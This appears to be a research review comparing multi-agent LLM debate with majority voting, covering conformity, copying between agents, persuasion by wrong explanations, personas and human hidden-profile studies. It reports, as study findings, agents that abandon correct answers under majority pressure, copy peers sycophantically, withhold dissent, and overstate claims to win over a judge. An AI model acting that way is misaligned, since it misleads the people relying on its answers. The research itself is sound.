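| Model and test | Single agent (%) | Vote of seven (%) | Debate (%) | Leader and supporters (%) |
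|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, competition mathematics | 80.0 | 86.4 | 74.8 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, hardest competition problems | 55.7 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, altered school word problems | 88.4 | 91.2 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, competition mathematics | 73.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, hardest competition problems | 79.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, altered school word problems | 94.4 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 94.8 |

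Most of the scheme's leads over the vote are small. The 0.8-point lead in the first row amounts to four problems out of 500. But the scheme uses far fewer tokens (word fragments), because most questions never reach the second step. On that same test it used about 1,100 tokens per question, while the vote used 5,200 and the debate 11,800. To compare the scheme with the vote at similar token use, Yoa and colleagues ran the whole scheme five times and took a vote on the results. This scored 88.0 per cent with 5,400 tokens, 1.6 points above the ordinary vote.

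The scheme aims for a "corrective regime", but its mathematics guarantees less than that name might suggest. Yoa and colleagues prove that the martingale theorem no longer applies to the leader, but the leader's belief could still rise, fall or stay the same. Another theorem guarantees a gain, but it assumes that reading a correct response makes the leader more accurate, which is the point in dispute.

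The main comparison also doesn't show that the leader benefits from what the other agents write. Confidence was a good guide to accuracy, with the most confident answers right 85.5 per cent of the time and those below 0.5 right 50.9 per cent of the time. A program could use the same signal to decide when to collect extra votes, which would take less computation. Until someone tests that scheme, some of the gain may come from knowing when to use more computation, as it did in *Debate Only When Necessary*.

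### Diversity at equal cost

If copies of a model gain little from discussion because they think alike, more varied agents should gain more. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tests this on 23 open models, from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, in more than 5,500 runs. It compares a three-round discussion among three agents with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. The researchers chose small models because discussion can't improve the answers of a model that already gets everything right.

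| Task | Single agent (%) | Discussion (%) | Vote of nine (%) | Discussion with varied personas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School word problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Discussion clearly beat a single agent on the last three tasks. It tied with the vote on three tasks and lost to it on commonsense questions. The agents wrote about as much text in both conditions, but discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents kept rereading one another's text. It also took 1.6 times as long.

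The experiment varied the agents in three ways, one of which was to give them personas. The personas were extreme, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and for each model the researchers picked the three whose representations in that model differed most. These personas lowered accuracy. Trios of near-identical personas did even worse, losing 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA relative to agents with no persona, so the drop does not seem to come from dissimilar agents failing to understand each other. Adopting a persona seems to make a small model less accurate, and varying the personas seems to reduce that loss a little.

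Varying the temperature had no measurable effect on a vote. Mixing different base models helped, but voting gained the same benefit with less compute. Across 80 teams of three models, discussion scored 1.04 points below a vote among nine answers from the same three models. Teams of four models scored about the same as their matched votes. In one arrangement on MMLU, where the weakest of four models had two seats, discussion beat the vote by 2.8 points, its only clear win in the study. A team's accuracy depended mostly on how good its members were, ranging from 93.7 per cent for three strong models to 75.6 for three weak ones.

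Almost all of the benefit came with the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent on the first answers to 87.2 after the agents had read one another's answers once, then stayed there through round five. Helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by 7.6 per cent to 4.0. Some of those changes need no reasoning, since an agent that joins the majority will usually improve. But joining the majority can't explain how mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of the wrong majorities they started with, or how teams of identical models overturned 42.9 per cent. Discussion in these teams did correct mistakes, and the martingale describes it poorly. Discussion still lost to voting because using the same amount of computing for extra votes produced at least as many corrections.

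The study also found a technical fault that can be mistaken for a failure of debate. A debate transcript grows with every round and can fill a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The model then has no room left to write and returns an empty answer, which the scoring program marks as wrong. With three agents, three rounds and 5,000 tokens per turn, a transcript reaches 45,000 tokens, too many for a window of 32,000. In some seven-agent debates with one of the larger models, more than 90 per cent of final answers were empty. In the comparison most affected, discussion trailed the vote by 1.84 points before the researchers enlarged the windows and by 0.06 afterwards. Researchers should therefore check for empty answers before reporting that long debates make models worse.

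### Rules that reward winning or agreeing

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute debate's failures to the goals that protocols give agents. They had pairs of different models look for errors in another model's work, and a judge decided between them. The models tended to miss different errors, so a judge that always sided with whichever model was right would have removed 18 to 77 per cent of the better model's mistakes.

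Actual protocols wasted most of this potential. Debaters who had to win over the judge misread the requirements to suit their case and made overconfident claims. Under this rule, four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone, on a measure that mainly rewards finding every error. When the debaters had to reach agreement, the stronger one often gave up a correct judgement, and the pair scored near the average of its members. These failures closely match competitive and protective regulation.

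The alternative protocol, which is close to epistemic regulation, asks debaters to supply evidence the other has missed, concede good points, and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checks that every quotation matches its source exactly. This protocol was the only one of the three whose average beat the stronger single model, and it also beat voting at the same token budget. However, it changes several things at once, and the quotation checks might help even without the change of goal.

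Chen, Niu and colleagues support the result with a theorem that ranks collaboration first and competition last. The ranking partly reflects their definitions. They judge competition by its worst outcome, in which debaters who aim only to persuade send messages that carry no information, but they judge the other two protocols by their best outcome. The theorem therefore shows that competition comes with no guarantee, which is weaker than showing that it must do worse.

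Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, found the same weakness in assigned opposition. They compared several arrangements of one 7-billion-parameter model, Pangu, with a single answer. In "reflection", one agent answers and another criticises and revises the answer, with no further exchange.

| Arrangement | Hard word problems (points gained) | Science questions (points gained) | Programming (points gained) |
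|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among equals | +0.4 | +3.4 | +1.2 |
| Assigned opponents and a judge | −13.3 | −4.4 | −5.5 |
| Reflection | +6.1 | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| One agent plans, another carries out the plan | +1.7 | −7.5 | +8.5 |

A single round of criticism beat open discussion on all three tasks, and it used far fewer tokens on the science questions, where some debates ran to about 70,000 tokens. Li and colleagues did not include a vote, so we cannot tell from the table whether any arrangement beats one. But a gain of 0.4 or 1.2 points over a single answer gives little reason to expect that discussion would beat a vote.

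### Tasks, model strength and diversity

The kind of task matters because it affects how often wrong answers coincide. In mathematics, independent mistakes tend to produce different numbers, so the right answer can win a vote with modest support, and discussion can't easily improve on that. Multiple-choice questions have only a few options, often including a tempting wrong one, so mistakes coincide more often. Zhao and colleagues compared a vote among 20 answers with a discussion among four agents that had the same overall budget and were scored after three rounds. On competition mathematics, ordinary discussion lost three of the four comparisons across two small models, by up to three points. On GPQA, which is multiple-choice, it beat the vote with both models, by 3.2 and 3.8 points.

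Discussion also beat the vote on average across all eight subjects in that study, by 74.8 per cent to 71.6 with Qwen3-4B and by 60.1 to 58.2 with OLMo 3 7B. Most of the Qwen3-4B lead comes from 60 questions about moral disputes, on which discussion scored 50 per cent and the vote 30. Without those questions, the lead is 0.8 points. Discussion may be most promising for checking someone else's work for errors, as in the experiments by Chen, Niu and colleagues, because one agent can point to a specific flaw that the others can verify.

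Discussion helps only if the model is strong enough to recognise a good argument but still makes mistakes it can correct. Zhao and colleagues saw no improvement across rounds with the older Qwen2.5-3B and a steady gain with Qwen3-4B. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 99.7 per cent on arithmetic with a vote and 98.7 after one round of discussion, while on CommonsenseQA it scored 87.2 with a vote and 87.9 with discussion. Longer private reasoning also seems to leave fewer mistakes for discussion to correct. When Li and colleagues let Pangu think before answering, discussion's advantage on the science questions fell from 3.4 points to 1.5, and reflection lowered the programming score by 4.3. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems on problems that those systems still get wrong.

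Diversity sometimes helps when agents succeed on different questions, but not when they only sound different. Zhao and colleagues created variants of a model by making small random changes to its weights. They chose four that together covered as many training questions as possible, even if none was the best individually. Discussion among these four averaged 77.0 per cent with Qwen3-4B, compared with 75.5 for a vote among variants chosen for their individual scores. With OLMo the figures were 62.6 and 60.7.

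To measure what discussion contributed, Zhao and colleagues applied the same final judging step before and after it. Judging the first answers gave 76.5 per cent, and judging after three rounds of discussion gave 78.5 per cent. The comparison does not hold computation equal, but it rules out the judge as the source of the gain.

Even well-chosen groups fall well short of the accuracy they would reach if they always adopted a correct answer that one member had at the start. In one test on 300 MMLU questions, at least one of the four Qwen variants was initially right on 84.0 per cent of the questions, while the vote was right on 72.3 per cent. Five rounds of discussion raised the group's accuracy to 76.3 per cent, closing about a third of that gap. By then, the share of questions on which at least one agent was right had also fallen to 76.3 per cent. On the rest, every agent that had started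 with the right answer had given it up.

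## Do models change their answers because of reasons or because of the majority?

An agent may change its answer during a debate because it read a good argument, because it gave in to the majority, or because it was so unsure that it would have answered differently if simply asked again. An experiment with GPT-4o separated these causes. The largest share of changes happened when agents saw nothing from their peers. Seeing the others' answers accounted for fewer changes, and reading their reasons for fewer still.

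In the 1950s, Solomon Asch studied how a majority influences people's answers. His subjects judged which of several lines matched another in length, after hearing the answers of people who were secretly working for him. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) describes a version with 123 students, in which the group deliberately gave the wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but in the group they went along with about a third of the wrong answers. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell only to 25 per cent when people had money at stake.

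Asch could attribute these errors to the group because people hardly ever misjudge such lines when they are alone. The questions models debate are much harder, so an agent that abandons a correct answer may already have been unsure of it. Following the other agents is also sensible if they are usually right.

### Majorities in logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* examined debates step by step, using puzzles in which every player has a hidden role. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Suppose there are three players, exactly one of them a spy:

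- Violet says that the number of spies is odd.
- Uma says that Violet is lying.
- Xavier says that exactly one of Violet and Xavier is a knave.

Violet's statement is true, so Violet isn't a knave. Xavier's statement therefore amounts to "I am a knave", which would be a lie from a knight and the truth from a knave. Xavier must be the spy, which makes Violet a knight and Uma a knave.

The protocol has three phases:

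1. Each agent assigns a role to every player and states its confidence.
2. The agents discuss one player at a time. They state whom they agree and disagree with and why, and then each writes a new solution to the whole puzzle.
3. Each agent gives a final solution, and a vote decides each player's role separately. A stronger model, GPT-5, can break ties.

The researchers varied six things: the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents saw one another's confidence, the order in which they discussed the players, whether they went through the players once or twice, and puzzle size. The default team had a strong, a mid-level and a weak model (GPT-5 nano, Qwen Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Of the three other mixed teams, one had an overconfident weak model, one had the widest spread of ability and confidence, and one had only strong models. The last two teams each used three copies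 of a single model, a strong one in the first team and a weak one in the second.

| Players in the puzzle | Average agent before debate (%) | Average agent after debate (%) | Group vote before debate (%) | Group vote after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.3 | 77.1 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| 6 | 27.1 | 55.6 | 6.0 | 46.7 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 44.9 | 3.3 | 36.0 |

These are some of the largest gains in the literature, but the comparison with the vote overstates the benefit of debate. The vote decides each role separately, so it can combine parts of three solutions into one that no agent proposed. This makes it a poor baseline, less accurate than even the average agent. The agents' improvement during debate is more informative, but they rewrote their whole solution after discussing each player, and an agent working alone might also have improved over that many attempts.

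Teams that started with more accurate solutions finished with more accurate ones, and initial accuracy predicted success better than any feature of the protocol. Larger teams also did better, though the fourth member was always the strongest model available. Discussion order and a second pass had no reliable effect.

The researchers also tracked whether each agent started in the majority or the minority. Agents in a correct majority stayed right more than 97 per cent of the time, while those in a wrong majority usually stayed with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash left a wrong majority in 34.4 per cent of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 per cent, and the weaker Flash-Lite, in the default team, in only 3.6 per cent. The researchers attribute this to majority pressure, but these agents had chosen the wrong answer themselves, so they may have kept it because they believed it.

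Agents in the minority provide a better test because their first answer differs from the majority's. They were more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards the first answer, which is nearly the opposite of conformity.

Agents rarely overturned a wrong majority, but doing so raised the group's final accuracy more than any other kind of change, especially in the larger puzzles. This is unsurprising, since most other changes don't alter the group's answer.

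Following good arguments was the behaviour that best predicted a correct answer. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated the agents' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing from 1 to 4. Agents that followed highly rated reasons ended up right more than 90 per cent of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55 per cent of the time. However, DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct solution and told to give the top rating for agreement only to agents that also acted correctly. The ratings therefore partly measured the outcome they were supposed to predict.

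### A second look without peers

Measuring the influence of peers requires knowing what the same agent would have done without them. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the researchers studied 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. Each agent then reconsidered its first answer separately under three conditions: alone, with the other agents' answers, and with their answers and reasons.

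If an agent changed its answer when alone, Hao and colleagues counted this as self-revision, whatever it did in the other conditions. If it kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer in the second condition, they counted this as conformity. If it changed to a peer's answer only after seeing reasons, they called this "reasoning-only peer adoption", which is the closest thing to persuasion in the experiment.

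| What the agent did | Cases | Share of 5,200 (%) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | 1,923 | 37.0 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Conformity | 960 | 18.5 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Persuasion by reasons | 487 | 9.4 | 146 | 166 | 175 |
| No change in any condition | 1,687 | 32.4 | – | – | – |
| Any other pattern | 143 | 2.8 | – | – | – |

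Self-revision was twice as common as conformity and four times as common as persuasion. It also changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Persuasion made slightly more answers wrong than right, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The exact shares depend on how the researchers counted. They counted an agent that would have changed its answer anyway only as self-revision, though its peers' reasons might also have convinced it. Each agent reconsidered alone only once, so some unstable answers probably ended up in the conformity group. The wording of the prompt also matters. In a separate test on GPQA, GPT-4o changed 16.7 per cent of its answers when asked to "reconsider" and 8.8 per cent when asked to answer again.

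Even so, the experiment provides the answers-only comparison that the tests of ReConcile lacked. Hao and colleagues looked at agents that had kept their first answers when working alone, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, those that had been right switched to a wrong answer about 24 per cent of the time. Those that had been wrong, and had at least one correct peer, switched to the right answer about 33 per cent of the time. Adding reasons raised these figures to 32 and 40 per cent.

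GPT-4o therefore favoured correct answers somewhat, but just as much without the explanations. Perhaps seeing an alternative was enough to make it check its answer. The explanations made agents more willing to switch both from wrong answers to correct ones and from correct answers to wrong ones, by nearly the same amount. The theory of sociocognitive conflict instead predicts that explanations will lead to more corrections without a matching loss of correct answers.

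The number of peers who agreed with an agent made a much bigger difference. Agents with a correct answer and three peers who shared it gave it up only 6 per cent of the time, with or without reasons. Agents that were right but had no support gave up their answer in 68 per cent of cases after seeing the others' answers. Seeing their reasons as well raised this to 96 per cent. There were only 98 such cases, but both rates are well above the rate at which Asch's subjects gave in.

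In another test, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and controlled how many of its four peers gave the right answer. The agent saw its peers' answers but not their reasons. When no peer was correct, agents found the right answer in 5.6 per cent of cases. One correct peer raised this to only 14.0 per cent, but two raised it to 61.2 per cent and three to 89.2 per cent.

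Exchanging reasons did not make the models' majority vote more accurate than having each model reconsider alone. A majority vote on the first answers was right on 76.22 per cent of the 4,900 questions. The vote was right on 77.35 per cent after self-revision and on the same percentage after a full exchange of answers and reasons, though the exchange used 57 per cent more tokens. Compared with self-revision, the exchange corrected the majority answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

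Other models behave differently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 per cent of its answers when alone on the questions where its copies disagreed, and conformity was more common than self-revision. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent of its answers when alone, and fewer when it could see its peers' answers. The proportions in the table therefore apply to GPT-4o, and a designer would have to measure them again for another model.

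*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a panel of seven models from seven companies, which judged whether computer programs were correct. The models were unanimous on 39.5 per cent of the programs before debate and 95.2 per cent after one round, but the panel's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3 per cent moved towards the majority.

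The control conditions weaken the case for conformity. Asking the judges to look again, without showing them anything from their peers, reproduced 79.6 per cent of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the others' verdicts without reasons reproduced 91.5 per cent. The full debate increased unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than verdicts alone. The judges had to write their verdict before any explanation, so a second look may have removed hasty mistakes. When a panel has only one dissenter, correcting that judge's mistake makes the panel unanimous without changing its majority verdict.

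The judges were still open to social influence. When Shu showed them random verdicts with stock justifications, 89.5 per cent of the changes they made followed the random majority. The figures for the main debate also exclude any program for which a judge's response was unreadable. Such responses were most common when the judges were divided, so many contested programs are missing.

### Explanations that persuade without being right

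Agents might ignore their peers' reasons, or read them without detecting that the reasons are wrong. To distinguish these possibilities, Hao and colleagues wrote messages from an imaginary peer, all supporting the same wrong answer. They used 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to be misled, and told the model that its earlier answer was the correct one. They then gave the same messages to two other models.

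| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3-Plus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and general remarks that did not solve the problem | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o yielded more often to general remarks that only looked like reasoning than to a bare answer, although this effect nearly disappeared in other versions of the test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash yielded less often to such remarks than to a bare answer. All three models yielded most often to a specific wrong explanation. The messages differed in length as well as content, but the results suggest that models respond to what an explanation contains and are less good at recognising when it is false.

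### Trust and copying between agents

An agent may also defer to peers because of their record. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, created KAIROS, a benchmark that resembles a quiz contest. A model first reads an invented history of earlier rounds, in which its peers agreed with it anywhere from never to always. It then gets a new question along with the peers' answers. The experimenters know how the model answers the question alone, so they can make the peers support that answer, propose a tempting wrong one, or give some other answer.

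When its peers gave a tempting wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B kept its correct one 67.5 per cent of the time if the peers had never agreed with it before, but only 54.0 per cent if they always had. When the model was wrong and the peers were right, a history of agreement raised the rate at which it adopted their answer from 67.1 to 72.5 per cent. This gain was smaller than the loss in correct answers kept. A history of agreeing with the model is also a poor sign of a peer's competence, unless the model is usually right.

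Song and colleagues report that social influence made models less accurate overall, because they lost more correct answers than they gained. The experiment's design contributes to this result, since two of the three kinds of peer push a correct model towards an error and only one offers a mistaken model the right answer.

Other researchers call agents' deference to one another sycophancy, which usually means a model agreeing with its user to please them. In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o debate the smaller GPT-4o mini and found that agents copied answers without reasoning of their own in 21 to 42 per cent of possible exchanges, depending on the task. In one example, Kristin and her son Justin visit her mother Carol, and the question is how Carol is related to Justin. One agent answers "grandmother" and the other "mother". Each then adopts the other's answer,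 so they still disagree.

In most of the cases Pitre and colleagues counted, two agents quickly agreed on a wrong answer and gave almost identical explanations. Near-identical wording is reasonable evidence of copying, but an agent convinced by a bad argument might also repeat it. In more than 20 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong answer, one of the agents had mentioned the right one.

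*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5-mini to score how far agents echoed each other. Across groups debating CommonsenseQA questions, this score correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned correct answers. But the scoring instructions treated changing to match another agent as a sign of sycophancy, so an agent that switches often will tend to score high on both measures.

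The source of this deference is uncertain. Du and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback had made their agents agreeable. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this by comparing models from four families before and after such training. Both versions tended to replace correct answers, though the feedback training reduced the problem somewhat. If this finding holds, agents learn to follow a consensus from ordinary text, and gentler feedback training won't remove the habit.

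Copying resembles protective conflict regulation (giving in to a partner who seems more competent), and refusing to change an answer resembles competitive regulation (defending an answer to avoid losing). These studies use neither term, so the comparison is an interpretation. It covers only how agents behave, since nobody has shown that a model worries about looking incompetent. On this reading, the protective pattern seems more common. Pitre and colleagues' detector for agents repeating their own answers flagged about 3 to 7 per cent of cases, while their detectors for copying and swapping flagged 15 to 40 per cent.

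Self-revision isn't a form of conflict regulation, because it happens without a disagreement. Studies that count every changed answer as giving in will therefore overstate how often agents use protective regulation.

### Personas and the drift towards agreement

Giving agents different characters does not reliably keep their positions apart. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) paired two copies of Llama 3.2 3B to debate 362 controversial topics from an online forum. One played an evidence-driven analyst seeking truth, and the other an ethicist seeking to persuade. Neither was told to reach agreement, but the similarity of their final positions averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, where 1 is the maximum.

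The measure compares the meaning of two texts numerically, and two opposing statements about the same topic can score high. The arguments became less varied after the first round, which is more convincing evidence of convergence. The small increase between three and seven rounds suggests most of the convergence happened early.

In a second experiment, Reza told both debaters to be contrarian. They agreed much less consistently, but the persona may not be the only reason, because they also ran on a different model, gpt-oss-20B. Replacing a neutral moderator with a consensus-building one moved the contrarians towards agreement, while their self-reported confidence and effort stayed the same. The topics had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether agreement improved the debaters' views.

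Yao and colleagues used questions with correct answers. They wrote eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. When two copies of Qwen3-32B debated CommonsenseQA questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0 to 83.9 per cent across all combinations of personas, and two peacemakers scored lowest. When Qwen debated Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy ranged from 79.0 to 82.1 per cent, and two troublemakers scored highest.

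Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two types because most of the best groups in their wider set of tests were mixed. But on CommonsenseQA, the best combinations beat agents without personas by only 0.3 and 1.1 points, and picking the best of dozens of combinations will produce a small lead by chance. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5 per cent, higher than any of these pairs.

### Remedies and their effects

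Telling agents to think independently makes them less likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer, but also less likely to accept a correction. Hao and colleagues gave such an instruction to the fifth of agents that seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no measurable effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points when the researchers used the answer key to give the same kind of instruction only to vulnerable agents that were already right.

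Changing the instructions also had mixed results on KAIROS. When Song and colleagues told models to be confident and to evaluate their peers critically, accuracy with peers averaged 52.4 per cent. It averaged 48.2 per cent when they instead had models reflect on an answer before finalising it. In most of the models, such prompts widened the gap between accuracy alone and accuracy with peers. Models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, had the highest accuracy with peers, at 60.7 per cent, but they scored 65.6 per cent alone.

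Little evidence supports hiding confidence as a remedy. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, groups whose members could see one another's confidence correctly identified 2.3 percentage points more of the roles than groups whose members couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Pitre and colleagues changed the question instead of the agents. When their program detects copying or a stalled debate, a specially trained model rewrites the question to add guidance and remove ambiguity, and the agents continue. This reduced sycophancy by 7 to 30 per cent. In a mixed group of three models, it raised accuracy from 42 to 62 per cent on questions about family relationships and from 88 to 96 per cent on school word problems. The rewritten questions were about three times as long and included steps to follow, so much of the improvement may come from clearer instructions,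 which could also help a single agent.

Shu recommends checking answers before the agents see one another's verdicts. In the study of program judges, the judges disagreed on about two-thirds of the panel's errors before the debate. By the third round, they were unanimous on every remaining error. Shu also ran each program on a fifth of its test cases and replaced one judge's vote with the result. This corrected the panel's verdict on two programs when done before the debate, and on none when done after one round.

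## How much open dissent does a group need to correct a wrong majority?

A group that starts out mostly wrong can still reach the right answer if enough of the members who disagree say so. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate this threshold with a simple mathematical model in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*. In their illustrative case, agents that privately hold the right answer have to state it at least 45 per cent of the time. Open dissent has helped in most experiments with human committees and language models. For language models, though, sharing the facts each agent holds has helped far more than disagreeing.

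### Hidden profiles in human groups

Much of the evidence comes from hidden profile tasks, where group members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explain the problem with an example. Three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one fact for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each therefore sees four reasons for B and three for A, so all three vote for B, although together they have seven reasons for A.

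Discussion may not solve this problem, because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up. Suppose each person mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know then has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, chance of being mentioned, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one person knows. On average the group hears 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, so A's large advantage disappears. People also tend to mention facts that support their existing preference, which helps B further.

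Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the information was divided among the members, 18 per cent did. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if half the members leaned towards one wrong candidate and half towards the other, because arguing would bring out more facts. But 12 per cent of those groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24 per cent of groups whose members all leaned towards the same wrong candidate. The difference could easily be due to chance.

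In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) suspected that Stasser and Titus's experiment had not created enough disagreement. The information handed out in that experiment produced the intended pattern of opinions in at most 15 of 57 groups. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore asked people for their preferences first and used these to form the groups. Their 135 groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. In the hidden profile groups, each person saw only three of the best candidate's strengths but all three weaknesses, and all four strengths of each other candidate but only two weaknesses.

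| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row supports the Geneva group's claim that partners who are all wrong can help each other if they are wrong in different ways. The difference from the first row is only just statistically significant (p = .044). Groups split two to one did as well as groups whose three members each preferred a different candidate, so the amount of disagreement made no difference.

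Disagreement seems to have helped by bringing out more facts. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available information, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. One unanimous group chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that dissent is useless if members keep it to themselves, as people in organisations often do.

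### Language models with divided information

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, created HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks for language models. In one, four village leaders must evacuate to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that both towns are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. Each also knows one of these facts:

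- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the villagers should drive to North Hill.

On this task and two similar ones, people were right 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion and 38.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 improved from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent with discussion and scored 73.3 per cent with all the facts. Across the full benchmark, 15 models averaged 30.1 per cent after discussion, while single agents with all the information averaged 80.7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest after discussion, at 67.1 per cent, and GPT-5 nano did not improve.

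GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. The researchers kept only tasks that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. This selection guarantees that GPT-4.1 needs the hidden facts, but not that it will fail to share them.

Agents in such a group may fail to mention facts, or they may silently disagree with the majority. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied silent disagreement by giving 16 of 20 agents a private objection to a norm or policy, such as a full return to office work. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of these agents did not oppose it in group discussion. The experimenter then added a message from someone who voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone shared them. For seven of the eight models, this message greatly increased open opposition in at most 26 per cent of scenarios.

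The prompts told the objectors that they wanted to fit in, but conformity was still 52 to 92 per cent when the prompts left out both that goal and the suggestion that everyone else agreed. The main weakness of the comparison is that the objections came from the prompt and the policies had no right answer. An agent might be less willing to give up a solution it had worked out itself.

### A model of withheld dissent

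Mansuri and colleagues model what happens when agents withhold the right answer. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, either of which can be right or wrong. In each round, an agent sees other agents' latest statements and follows these rules:

1. If most of the statements match its belief, it states its belief.
2. If most of them contradict its belief, it states the majority's answer with probability $c$, the withholding rate. Otherwise it states its belief.
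3. If it withholds its belief, it adopts the majority's answer as its new belief with probability $a$, the internalization rate.
4. If it states its belief, it reconsiders with probability $\rho d$. Here $d$ is the share of visible statements that disagree with it, and $\rho$ measures how readily agents respond to disagreement. Reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability $r$.

If almost every agent is wrong and a small fraction $Z$ privately holds the right answer, the group can correct itself only if this fraction grows.

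A correct agent sees nothing but disagreement, so $d = 1$. If it withholds its belief, it remains correct with probability $1-a$. If it speaks, it remains correct unless it reconsiders and goes wrong, which happens with probability $\rho(1-r)$. The share of correct agents that remain correct is therefore

$$c(1-a) + (1-c)\,[1-\rho(1-r)]$$

The correct agents that speak can also convert others. Their statements make up a fraction $(1-c)Z$ of all statements, which is also the average amount of disagreement that a wrong agent sees. Each wrong agent becomes correct with probability $\rho r(1-c)Z$, and since nearly all agents are wrong, this adds about the same fraction to the correct minority. Dividing by $Z$ and adding the agents that remain correct gives the growth factor:

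$$\Lambda = c(1-a) + (1-c)\,[1-\rho(1-r)+\rho r] = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma$$

where $\gamma = \rho(2r-1)$ is the net correction rate. The minority loses $ca$ when agents withhold the right answer and then abandon it, and gains $(1-c)\gamma$ when agents speak. It grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that $c$ must be below the critical rate

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

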